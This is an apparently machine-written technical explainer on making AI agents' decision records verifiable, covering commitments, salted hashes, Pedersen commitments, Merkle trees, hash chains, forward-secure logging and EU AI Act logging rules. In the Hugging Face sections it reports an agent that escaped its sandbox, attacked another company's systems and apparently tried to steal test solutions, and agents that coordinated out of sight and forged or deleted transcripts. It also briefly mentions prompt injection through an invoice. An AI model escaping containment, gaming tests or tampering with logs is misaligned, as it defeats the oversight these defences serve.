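# Proving what an AI system observed and decided: commitments, authenticated logs and one-shot signatures

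## What a record of an AI decision has to prove

A decision record is a structured entry that states what an AI system decided and under what circumstances: the documents it had, the rules in force, the version of the model and the time. People consult these records when somebody disputes a decision. The record usually comes from the organisation that ran the system, which often has the most to lose from an unfavourable record. Cryptographic tools let an outsider check the record without taking the organisation's word for it. However, each tool covers only part of what may be in dispute, and people easily mistake proof that nobody has edited a record for proof that the record is true.

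Before today's AI agents existed, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed in *Decision Provenance* that records should cover the whole pipeline around an automated decision, including its inputs, the kind of decision it was, and its effects in other systems. They argued that when data passes between organisations, it usually can't be traced across the boundary, so nobody can later tell who is responsible for the result. They also observed that the law usually requires knowing who was involved and, in broad terms, what happened to the data, and seldom requires knowing how the algorithm works internally. A trustworthy record can often provide the required information without anyone having to examine the model's inner workings.

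### How an agent works, and who writes its log

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a model together with software, called a harness, that lets it do work. The harness assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the history of the case so far and any documents it has fetched, then sends it to the model. If the model's reply requests a tool, the harness carries out the request (a tool call), such as looking up a supplier or scheduling a payment. It adds the result to the history and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The context of a decision consists of the instructions, history, retrieved material, policy version, model version, time and requested action under which the model made it.

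The model works only from the input the harness gives it, and its output has no effect until the harness acts on it. The harness usually writes the log as well. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the harness and normally controls the machines, the storage and the keys.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that, by default, nothing except an agent's own log records each of its actions, so there is no independent record to check the log against. Its teaching example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Records are kept by the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway through which every message leaves. For one email, all three records agree on the recipient and the attachment. For another, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed the message in the chat window, and the gateway's record shows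 that it was sent, but the permission server has no record of the approval it had to issue under firm policy. Someone reading only the agent's log would see the user's confirmation and could take it for the required approval.

### One invoice, seven disputes

Suppose a company lets an accounts agent handle its suppliers' invoices. An emailed invoice for 4,800 euros gives new bank details for a supplier the company has paid for years. New bank details are a common sign of fraud, but the supplier may also have changed banks. Version 7 of the company's payment policy requires the agent to hold such an invoice until someone has confirmed the new account with the supplier. The agent reads the invoice, the policy and the earlier correspondence, then decides whether to hold or pay the invoice. The harness writes a decision record.

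Three months later the supplier complains that it never received the money. The company produces its record, and the argument can go in any of these directions:

1. Whether the record is unaltered. Somebody may have changed "pay" to "hold" on the day the complaint came in.
2. Whether it is current. The approval may be genuine but belong to last month's invoice, or to a time when version 6 of the policy applied.
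3. Whether it was the only decision. Asked the same thing five times, a model may answer "hold" four times and "pay" once, and the record of the fifth run will be perfectly genuine.
4. Whether the inputs are authentic, which here means whether the invoice, and any message confirming the new account, came from the supplier.
5. Whether the record is complete. The agent may also have read a warning from the supplier that appears nowhere in the log.
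6. Whether the model named in the record produced this answer from these inputs. A cheaper model might have done it, or a clerk.
7. Whether the answer depended on the invoice. The agent may have weighed the changed bank details, or it may have been going to pay anything under 5,000 euros whatever the document said.

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The fifth run in the third example is unaltered and correctly computed, but it is still misleading. Similarly, an honest agent given a forged invoice can produce a flawless record of a decision based on false information.

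It helps to define the claim before looking at any evidence. Zhao considers a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent follows the payment policy" does not meet this standard. "Every invoice with changed bank details that the agent paid in March met version 7, judged by the harness's log, the bank's list of payments and the file of supplier confirmations" comes much closer, but it still lacks a rule for reaching a verdict. Once the claim is fully specified, the auditor can find that the records support it, contradict it, or leave it undecidable, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

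The March claim is easier to contradict than to support. One payment to an unconfirmed account contradicts it, provided the file of confirmations is complete. To support it, an auditor needs evidence about every payment the claim covers, including any that the harness failed to log. Zhao has not tested the method on a real deployment, but this difference follows logically from a claim about "every" action.

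### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Three basic notions recur in nearly all the tools for checking records.

A hash function H turns a message m of any length into a short, fixed-length value H(m), called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 always gives 256 bits. The same message always gives the same hash, and changing 4,800 to 4,900 in an invoice gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two messages that share a hash, so a person who noted the hash of a record in March can tell in June whether the record is still the same. But a hash doesn't show who computed it. Anyone who alters a record can compute a new hash for the altered version, so it matters who holds the old one. Hashes are also often used to build commitments, which are short values that fix a message now so that its author can reveal it later.

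A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer has a secret key sk and publishes a matching public key pk. The signer computes a signature σ = Sign(sk, m) from the secret key and the message m, and anybody can run Verify(pk, m, σ), which accepts or rejects. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. A valid signature therefore shows that something holding the key signed exactly this message. It does not show whether the message is true, when it was signed, or whether the same key was also used to sign the opposite. The holder of an ordinary key can sign both "hold" and "pay" for the same invoice, and both signatures will verify.

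A nonce is a value used once, typically a long random number. Before accepting an approval, the company's payment system could pick a new nonce and require the agent's signed reply to contain it. An approval from last month contains last month's nonce, so the system rejects it. This works only if the payment system picks a new nonce each time and checks that the reply contains it.

### Who could cheat

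Anyone who controls the harness can attack all seven claims. The harness itself "cheats" when its code has a fault or an intruder has compromised it, and the operator may not know. A faulty harness can leave out an entry, record the wrong policy version, or give the model one document and log another. If it signs its entries, the false ones will still have valid signatures.

A dishonest operator can do all of this deliberately, and can wait until a complaint arrives before deciding what to put in the record. It can run the model again until it gets the answer it wants, keep two versions of the log for two audiences, or make up the supplier's confirmation. If it has the signing key, it can also sign everything again.

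An outside attacker who has not broken in has fewer options, but can still challenge four of the claims. The attacker can forge an invoice, which challenges the authenticity of the inputs, or submit it repeatedly until one run pays, which challenges uniqueness. An attacker who has intercepted an old approval can present it again as current. Text hidden in the invoice may also steer the model, so that the decision rests on an instruction nobody at the company saw. After a break-in, the attacker gains whatever powers the compromised machine had and can challenge the remaining claims too.

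The counterparty, here the supplier, is better placed to attack the same four claims because the company expects its messages and has its name on file. It can also deny sending an invoice it sent, or accuse an honest company of doctoring the log. A company whose only evidence is a file it could have edited would struggle to rebut that accusation, so honest operators have their own reason to want records they could not have altered.

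### A real reconstruction

An investigation in July 2026 raised several of these questions at once. An AI agent had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole intrusion. The company did not yet know which model the agent ran on. Its staff had used AI to analyse what the disclosure called the full log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 recorded events.

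Eleven days later Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, traces the agent to OpenAI, which had been running it in an internal test of hacking ability. The agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, took over someone else's sandbox, and attacked Hugging Face from there. The account reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It is worded more carefully than the earlier one, describing these as the actions "that we were able to recover", and the investigators had retrieved only some of the agent's logs.

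So 17,600 is a count of what survived, and the true total is unknown. The recovered logs came from the sandbox the agent had taken over, where it could run commands as administrator and so could, in principle, have edited or deleted them. Hugging Face matched these logs against its own platform's records, which strengthens the reconstruction. The company believes the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the problems, but presents this as its best reading of the evidence.

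Companies that sell logging tools have begun to cite the case. Brian Kuan, who develops an open-source recorder for agents, mentions it in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* and says that handing customers your own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". He plans to fund his work by selling an independent witness service, so he stands to gain from this argument, but the investigation supports it.

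### What the law asks for

The main legal duty to keep such logs comes from the European Union's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial change, support monitoring once it is on the market, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months. Unless a sector's own rules require longer, they may lawfully be deleted after that, and so may be unavailable in a later dispute.

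Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence. It lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must show the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems it prescribes no format or fields. Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. The Help Net Security piece, whose writer is building a tool for signing agents' logs, argues that a log that can be altered undetected is worthless as evidence, and that signed, chained entries kept out of the agent's reach would satisfy the aim of Article 12. The first claim is nearly right for any dispute in which the log's keeper is a suspect, but the second goes beyond the article's text.

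The duty applies only to high-risk uses, which include scoring credit applications, filtering job candidates and pricing insurance. Paying a supplier's invoice does not obviously count as one, so the company in the example may well be keeping its log by choice.

The duty also has not begun yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

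Two of the late standards concern logging: the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes both as serving Article 12. Neither was final in the autumn of 2026. The international text had reached the final-draft stage by early June, according to Smith, and Zhao lists it as still there in September, with the European one still under approval on 29 September. The catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives a forecast publication date of 30 May 2027. It could come sooner, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European standards bodies responsible, have allowed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the consultation before it goes well. If the standard is published on the forecast date, companies would have about six months before the first deadline.

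## Commitments: fixing a value without revealing it

The supplier's best protection would be a copy of every decision record about its invoices, sent the day the harness wrote it. The company has good reasons to refuse, because the record may contain correspondence that doesn't concern the supplier, as well as the company's payment policy, including any amount below which it checks less carefully. A commitment lets the company instead send a short value that fixes the record without revealing it. If the two later have a dispute, the company discloses the record and the supplier checks it against the value it received earlier.

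### Binding and hiding

To commit to a message m, the company picks a random value r, computes c = Com(m, r) and gives c to the supplier. To open the commitment, it reveals m and r, together called the opening. To verify, the supplier computes Com(m, r) itself and accepts if the result equals c.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two requirements for a commitment scheme. The commitment should reveal nothing about the message (hiding), and nobody should be able to open it to a different message (binding). Cryptographers define each requirement precisely as a game that every attacker must lose.

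In the binding game, the attacker plays the company. It produces one commitment c and two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), with different messages, and wins if both verify. A company that could win could open the same commitment as "hold" for the supplier and "pay" for its auditor, and both would accept. A scheme is computationally binding if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. It is perfectly binding if no commitment has valid openings to two different messages.

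In the hiding game, the attacker plays the supplier. It chooses two messages, say "hold" and "pay". A referee tosses a fair coin to pick one, commits to it using a fresh random r, and gives the attacker the commitment c. The attacker then guesses which message was picked. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between its success rate and 1/2. A scheme is computationally hiding if every realistic attacker's advantage is negligible, and perfectly hiding if the advantage is exactly zero even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Because the attacker chooses the messages, a scheme that passes this test protects a one-word answer as well as it protects a long document.

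No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose a scheme is perfectly hiding and the company has committed to "hold", producing c. A commitment to "pay" must be exactly as likely to produce c, or c would give information about the message. So some r′ exists for which Com("pay", r′) = c, and the scheme is not perfectly binding. A company with unlimited computing power could find r′ by trying every value. If a scheme is perfectly binding, each c fits only one message, and a supplier with unlimited computing power could find that message by trying every m and r.

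A designer must therefore choose which property will depend on limits to an attacker's computing power. Breaking binding is useful only before the dispute is over, whereas anyone who kept a copy of c could break hiding decades later. This is a reason to prefer perfect hiding for records about people.

### Why a bare hash hides little

A hash of the message alone, c = H(m), is binding but not hiding. It is binding because opening c to a second message would take two messages with the same hash. But an attacker can win the hiding game every time by computing H("hold") and H("pay") and seeing which one matches c.

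Amounts are hardly safer. An invoice of up to 10,000 euros has only a million possible totals, counting every cent. A single graphics card can compute more than 100 million hashes per second, so an attacker can try them all in less than a hundredth of a second.

The difficulty of guessing a message depends on how many messages are plausible, regardless of their length. A prompt may run to thousands of words, but most of it is often a template that former employees or suppliers have seen. If an attacker knows everything except the amount, the decision and the day within a 90-day quarter, 180 million candidates remain, and testing them all takes less than two seconds.

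An agent's log can easily have this weakness. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that encrypts each event's contents and logs a hash of the unencrypted contents. According to the paper, a verifier who receives only the log entry can confirm that it is genuine but learns nothing about the contents. But the hash includes no secret random value, and each entry shows the tool's name and the time in plain text. A verifier who suspects a payment to a particular supplier could guess the remaining details and test each guess against the hash. Encrypting the contents doesn't prevent this, because the verifier needs only the log entry. An event with long, unpredictable contents would resist the attack, but a scheduled payment might not.

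*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes storing hash commitments to the sensitive arguments of an agent's tool calls, so that the log can support later disclosure without holding personal data in bulk. The system is still under construction. Sensitive arguments tend to be short. A German account number, for example, has at most ten digits, so an attacker who knows the bank can try every one in 100 seconds. Commitments to such values hide them only if each commitment includes enough secret randomness.

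### The salted hash

The simplest fix is to compute c = H(r, m), hashing the message m together with a secret random number r, called a salt. An attacker who correctly guesses "pay" can no longer confirm it without the salt. If the salt is 256 bits long, there are about 10^77 possible salts, and trying them all for a single guess would take about 10^69 seconds at 100 million attempts per second.

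Hiding here is computational, and the usual proof treats H as a random function, because a hash function could in theory resist collisions and still leak part of its input. Binding follows from collision resistance, as with the bare hash, provided the boundary between salt and message is clear. If the software joins the two strings with no separator, the salt 41 with the amount 4800 and the salt 414 with the amount 800 both give 414800, and the company can open the same commitment to either amount. Fixing the length of the salt prevents this.

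Password databases usually store the salt next to the hash, but a commitment's salt has to stay secret until the opening. Each commitment also needs its own salt. If a hundred entries share one, opening any entry reveals it, and the reader can then test guesses about the other ninety-nine.

### The Pedersen commitment

Torben Pedersen published a scheme in 1991 that hides perfectly. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, in which only the remainder after division by p counts. Within this arithmetic the parties agree on a group of q numbers, where q is also prime, and on two of its members, g and h, each of which produces the whole group when raised to successive powers. To commit to a number m between 0 and q − 1, the company picks r at random from the same range and computes

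c = g^m · h^r (mod p).

Since r is random, h^r is equally likely to be any member of the group. Multiplying by g^m only shuffles the members, so c is also equally likely to be any of them, whatever m is. No computer can therefore learn anything about m from c alone.

Binding depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent x for which h = g^x. Nobody has published a practical way of doing this on an ordinary computer for a large, well-chosen group. Suppose the company nevertheless finds two openings of the same c, with m ≠ m′. Then

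g^m · h^r = g^m′ · h^r′, and so g^(m − m′) = h^(r′ − r).

The two random values must differ, or the equation would force m and m′ to be equal. Replacing h with g^x and comparing exponents gives

x = (m − m′) / (r′ − r) (mod q).

Anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can therefore compute the discrete logarithm. If that is infeasible, so is cheating.

A toy example shows both halves. Take p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 9, and let 1 stand for "hold" and 2 for "pay". Committing to "hold" with r = 4 gives 2^1 · 9^4, which leaves remainder 12 when divided by 23. Opening the commitment as "pay" with r = 6 gives 2^2 · 9^6, which also leaves remainder 12. In a group this small, anybody can find the second opening. The formula then gives x = (1 − 2)/(6 − 4), which is 5 modulo 11, and 2^5 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 23, which matches h.

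By the same calculation, if the company chose h by picking x and computing g^x, it can open any of its commitments to any message, because it knows x. The parties should instead derive h by hashing a public phrase, so that nobody learns x. Someone with a large quantum computer could still find x by computing a discrete logarithm and then make false openings, but could not find out what was inside an old commitment.

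Multiplying two Pedersen commitments also gives a commitment to the sum of their messages, which the company can open using the sum of their random values. If the company has committed to each payment in March, an auditor can multiply the commitments, ask the company to open only the total, and compare it with the bank statement. For single records, the salted hash is simpler and accepts messages of any length. With Pedersen's scheme, the company must first hash a long document to a number, so binding then also depends on the hash function.

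### What to commit to, and when

Balan and colleagues give two reasons to commit to a value: to show that one knew something before an event, and to show that a choice did not depend on information that came out later. Both depend on the order of events.

In the invoice case, the company should commit to its policy, its standing instructions, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and the random seed before the invoice arrives. Models usually generate each word partly at random, and the seed is the number that starts the random generator. A company that picks the seed after reading the invoice can try different seeds until the model outputs "pay".

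Committing to the seed early is not enough if the company can predict the invoice. It is safer if the company commits to one number, the supplier then sends another, and the seed is the hash of both. Neither side can choose its number to suit the other's, because each fixes its own before seeing the other's.

The harness commits to the invoice before passing it to the model, and does the same with every document the agent fetches. It commits to the model's answer before the payment system acts on it. The events in *Agent Flight Recorder* include much of this: the policy version and its verdict, any human approval, the exact command, its effects, and hashes of the retrieved sources and of the agent's software. They do not include the model's weights or the seed, so an auditor could check which documents went into a decision but would lack what they need to repeat the model's computation exactly.

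Many companies rent access to a model and never hold its weights, so only the provider can commit to them. Balan and colleagues suggest that providers publish such commitments. A regulator could then check a commitment by having the provider open it, or the commitment could support zero-knowledge proofs that an answer came from the committed model. If the weights are public, a bare hash identifies the model, because anyone can hash the published file and compare the results.

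*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) shows why these commitments have to exist before an audit begins. It studies systems in which several parties train and run a model together without showing one another their data. When an auditor later asks for the data, a party can supply something different from what it originally used, by mistake or on purpose. The paper's system, Arc, gives the client a short receipt with each prediction. The receipt ties together the training data, the model and the prediction, so the audit has to use the originals. Arc's method of checking data against short commitments was up to 10,000 times faster than methods using hashes or additive commitments like Pedersen's, which matters when the data is an entire training set.

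How useful a commitment is to the supplier depends on when the company makes it. If the company commits to its record on the day the complaint arrives, the commitment is still binding, but it fixes only what the company chose to write that day. The supplier needs evidence that c existed in March, and the simplest evidence is having received it then.

Even an early commitment proves little if the company can make several. It could send one commitment to "hold" and another to "pay", without naming an invoice in either, and later open whichever suits it. Each commitment must therefore name its invoice, and the supplier must be able to check that no other commitment exists for that invoice.

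A commitment also cannot force anyone to open it. The company may say, truthfully or not, that it has lost the salt. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the stored contents disappear and no other copy exists, the commitment proves only that there was a log. They leave access to the evidence to a separate agreement between the operator and its counterparties or regulator. Such an agreement could have a third party keep a copy, or let an arbitrator count a missing opening against the company.

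### Opening one entry and not the rest

The company can commit to each field of a record separately, using a separate salt for each. It can then show the supplier the invoice and the decision while keeping its policy hidden. If it committed to the whole record as a single message, it could only open the commitment by revealing the whole record. A Merkle tree can combine the separate commitments into one value.

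Encryption keys allow the same choice across a log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, a master secret produces a key for each batch of events, called an epoch, and the epoch key produces a key for each event:

K_t = HKDF(master, t) and k_t,i = HKDF(K_t, i),

where t identifies the epoch, i identifies the event, and HKDF is a standard one-way function for deriving keys. To investigate three events out of a thousand, an auditor receives three keys, decrypts those events and checks that the contents match the hashes in the log. The auditor cannot work back from an event's key to the epoch key, or sideways to the key of another event.

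A court may demand more than three keys. Anyone who obtains an epoch key can derive the key to every event in that epoch (100 events in most of the paper's tests), and anyone who obtains the master secret can open the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme gives selective disclosure in a cooperative audit but not under compulsion. For future work, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that an event took place and complied with a policy without revealing its contents.

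An easier measure is to give every event an independent random key. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 100,000 events take up 3.2 megabytes, so deriving them from one secret would save very little storage. A court could still demand the whole file of keys, but a thief or a loosely drafted order could no longer expose a whole batch of events by obtaining one short secret.

### Erasing contents while the log still verifies

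The GDPR, the European data protection law, requires organisations to erase personal data they no longer need, and often to erase it when the person concerned asks. It covers an invoice from a self-employed supplier, which contains a name and bank details. But deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log looks like tampering. With cryptographic erasure, the company avoids this conflict by destroying the contents, or the key or salt that gives access to them, and leaving the commitment in place. A hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, still verifies if it covers only the commitments.

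*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) builds this into a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. When the retention period ends, the software clears an entry's encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the erasure. Kodathala writes that the contents become unrecoverable while the fact and outcome of every decision remain provable. This is true of long or unpredictable contents, but the log keeps a digest of the contents, which the paper describes as a plain SHA-256 hash. Anyone with a copy of the digest can still test guesses at a short message such as "approve the 4,800 euro invoice". If the software hashed the contents with a salt and deleted the salt along with them, nobody could check such guesses.

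Erasing an event is harder with derived keys than with independent keys, where the company would only have to delete that event's key. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, deleting a derived key achieves nothing while the epoch key survives, because the company can derive the event's key again. They conclude that the company must destroy or re-encrypt the epoch key. But their formula derives the epoch key from the master secret, so the company would have to destroy that secret too. Before destroying either, it would have to save separate keys for everything it wanted to keep.

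Erasure also destroys evidence. The AI Act's minimum retention period, where it applies, is only six months, so a supplier that complains after eight months may find that nobody can open the commitment. A dishonest company could use data protection as an excuse to remove an awkward record, although a logged erasure dated the day after a complaint would look suspicious. A supplier that received the opening at the time of the decision can still prove what the record contained. A log entry also cannot prove that the company erased every copy of the salt.

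Whether the leftover value is itself personal data remains partly open. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addresses this in its final guidelines on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers copy and nobody can easily edit. The EDPB treats a salted hash of personal data as personal data, and considers unsalted hashes generally too weak for a public blockchain. Once the salt is deleted, it says, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original, provided the salt was well chosen and never leaked, and the algorithm has not been broken. The EDPB is more confident about perfectly hiding commitments. It calls what remains after the data and the random value are deleted "useless", because nobody can recover or even recognise the original from it. By that reasoning, a Pedersen commitment is safer to leave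 behind than a salted hash.

The EDPB says that erasing data held outside the blockchain may be enough, depending on the method and the facts, but it does not give this a general approval. It accepts keyed hashes and commitments where storing personal data on a blockchain is necessary, but elsewhere in the same guidelines it advises against putting hashed personal data there. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, had asked it to confirm that destroying the decryption keys or deleting the outside data satisfies the right to erasure. The EDPB (2026) did not adopt requests to recognise particular cryptographic approaches as fully compliant, and its consultation report lists them among the misinterpretations of its draft.

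Whether a salted hash is personal data may also depend on who holds it. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft opened for consultation in July 2026, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify somebody. A salted hash would then be personal data for a company that still has the salt and the invoice, but possibly anonymous for an outside auditor who has no realistic way of getting either. It would stop being anonymous for the auditor if the auditor was likely to pass it to someone who could identify the supplier. Other details in the entry, such as a payment time and an invoice number, may also identify a person even after the company has deleted the salt.

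## Append-only logs: hash chains, Merkle trees and outside anchors

A commitment fixes a single record. The company in the invoice example writes thousands of records, and it could honour every commitment while dropping an awkward record, adding a new one or changing their order. An append-only log links the records so that outsiders can detect any change other than an addition at the end. The company can still alter or delete the file, and only someone who has kept the right piece of evidence will be able to tell.

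### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose somebody changes entry 3 of a five-entry log from "pay" to "hold". Entry 4 still contains the hash of the old entry 3, so a verifier who hashes the new entry 3 finds a mismatch. Deleting entry 3, inserting a new entry beside it or swapping it with a neighbour also breaks a link.

Entry 5 is the last one, so no other entry contains its hash. Someone can change or remove it and every remaining link will still match. They can also remove entries 4 and 5 together, because the first three entries form a valid chain on their own.

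A more careful forger who changes entry 3 also updates the hash stored in entry 4. That changes entry 4, so the forger updates the hash stored in entry 5 too, and all five entries match again. A computer can do this for a million entries in seconds. The chain is useful mainly because the hash of the last entry, called the head, depends on everything before it. A supplier who noted the head on 31 March can check every March entry against that one value. If nobody outside the company has the head, the chain catches little more than edits made without updating the later hashes.

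The idea comes from Haber and Stornetta (1991), who set out in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* to design a timestamping service that could not issue a false date even if it colluded with a customer. Each certificate contains a sequence number, the time, the customer's identity, the hash of the document and linking information from the previous certificate. The service also tells each customer who made the next request. To back-date a document to March, the service would have to put the document's hash into a certificate that another customer has held since March. To post-date it to June, the service would need the hashes from requests that customers have not yet made. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could still prepare a false chain so long that anyone checking it would give up before reaching the end.

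### Eight entries in a Merkle tree

A hash chain makes it expensive to prove anything about one entry. To show the supplier that its invoice is in the log, the company has to hand over every entry from that one to the head. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

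```
                    root
            /                  \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of entry 6, h56 = H(h5, h6), h5678 = H(h56, h78), and the root is H(h1234, h5678).

Suppose the supplier has the root and wants proof that entry 6 is in the log. The company sends entry 6 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The supplier hashes the entry to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with the result. If the final hash equals the root, entry 6 is in the log at that position. To pass off a different entry, the company would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

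The proof reveals little about the other seven entries, but it includes h5, the hash of the neighbouring entry. If that entry is short and unsalted, the supplier can test guesses about it against h5, as described for bare hashes. The company prevents this by building the tree from salted commitments.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to a Merkle tree proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 agent actions. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reported that proving a log of 80 million events contained one randomly chosen event could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype tree.

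Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, had already used trees to combine many timestamp requests into one value. Crosby and Wallach added an efficient way to show that a growing log has kept its past. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday, when the supplier noted its root, and has eight on Friday. Monday's root was H(h1234, h56). The company now sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the supplier makes two calculations:

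H(h1234, h56), which must equal Monday's root, and

H(h1234, H(h56, h78)), which must equal Friday's root.

The same two values, h1234 and h56, go into both roots and together fix the first six entries, so Friday's log begins with exactly the entries in Monday's log. This is a consistency proof, and once it succeeds, the supplier can throw away Monday's root and keep only Friday's.

Both proofs work only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the log's keeper knows nobody will check a particular entry or root, it can tamper with that part freely. In their design, people who submit events pass each new root to auditors immediately, so that the submitters can't later help the keeper replace it. This requires at least one honest auditor.

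### Two lists with one root

Eight entries pair off neatly, but most logs have an awkward number. Bitcoin, which uses a Merkle tree for the transactions in each block, handles an odd one out by pairing it with itself. With three entries, the root is

H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h3)).

If a Merkle tree duplicates the last entry when the number of entries is odd, a list of three entries has the same root as a list of four in which the fourth repeats the third. In a payment log, this could make it impossible to tell from the root whether a supplier was paid once or twice.

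Voight (2012), in *Full Disclosure*, described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker would take a valid block, repeat some of its transactions without changing the root, and send the altered block to a victim's computer. The computer would reject the block as invalid and store its identifier, so it would then ignore the genuine block with the same identifier. Bitcoin's developers responded by changing the software to reject blocks with repeated transactions before saving them. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* lists one variation of the flaw that came back in 2016 and another that developers found and fixed in 2023.

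The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built for agents also duplicates the last leaf when the number of entries is not a power of two, as in the batches of 100 used in most of their tests. The root alone therefore does not determine how many entries a batch had, though a verifier who reads the whole batch would notice a repeat because the entries have sequence numbers.

The usual remedy is to commit to the number of entries along with the root. If the company signs "three entries, with this root", it cannot later present four. Crosby and Wallach tie each root to a version number and fill empty places with a special marker instead of a copy. Another method leaves the odd entry unpaired and joins it higher up the tree. The three-entry root is then H(H(h1, h2), h3), which differs from the root of the four-entry list.

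A verifier who knows the number of entries also knows the tree's shape, which prevents a related forgery. Two 32-byte hashes side by side make 64 bytes, so a 64-byte entry may also pass as a pair of hashes. A forger could use such an entry to "prove" that the log contains entries below it that nobody logged. The verifier can see that this proof has too many steps for the tree. Zhang's log also adds a zero byte to each entry before hashing it, so that the hash of an entry can't pass for the hash of a pair.

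### Changing the key after every entry

An intruder who takes over the machine that writes a log will often find the signing key there too, and can use it to forge old entries. One defence is to replace the key after every entry and destroy the old one. In a 1997 report, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called the resulting property forward integrity, meaning that an intruder can't forge entries written before the break-in.

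Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, give a simple construction. The logging machine shares a starting secret A_0 with a trusted machine elsewhere. For entry j it computes

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j) and then A_(j+1) = H(A_j),

where Y_j is a hash covering the log so far, and a MAC is a checksum that only somebody with the key can compute. The machine then erases A_j. Since nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds A_501 but cannot work out any earlier key. The trusted machine still has A_0, so it can recompute every key and check every entry.

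The intruder can delete old entries but can't replace them, and the trusted machine will detect the gap at its next check. A closing entry marks the end of each completed log, so the intruder can't pass off a shortened log as a finished one.

Nothing protects entries written after the break-in, because the machine will then write, in Schneier and Kelsey's words, "whatever the attacker wants it to write". An intruder who breaks in before the machine has replaced its current key can also forge the entry in progress. The only way to shorten the exposed period is to send entries, or hashes of them, to the trusted machine more often.

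*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recounts the findings of an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of forged tool calls. A log with forward integrity would have protected entries made before an agent gained control of the logging machine, but a false tool call recorded afterwards would have looked as valid as a true one.

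Forward integrity also assumes that the operator was honest when the log began. A dishonest operator can keep a copy of A_0 and recompute all the keys. Signature schemes with the same property let outsiders check entries without being able to forge them, but the operator can keep the first secret key of those too. Changing keys therefore protects an honest operator against an intruder, but gives the supplier almost no protection against the operator.

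### Forks

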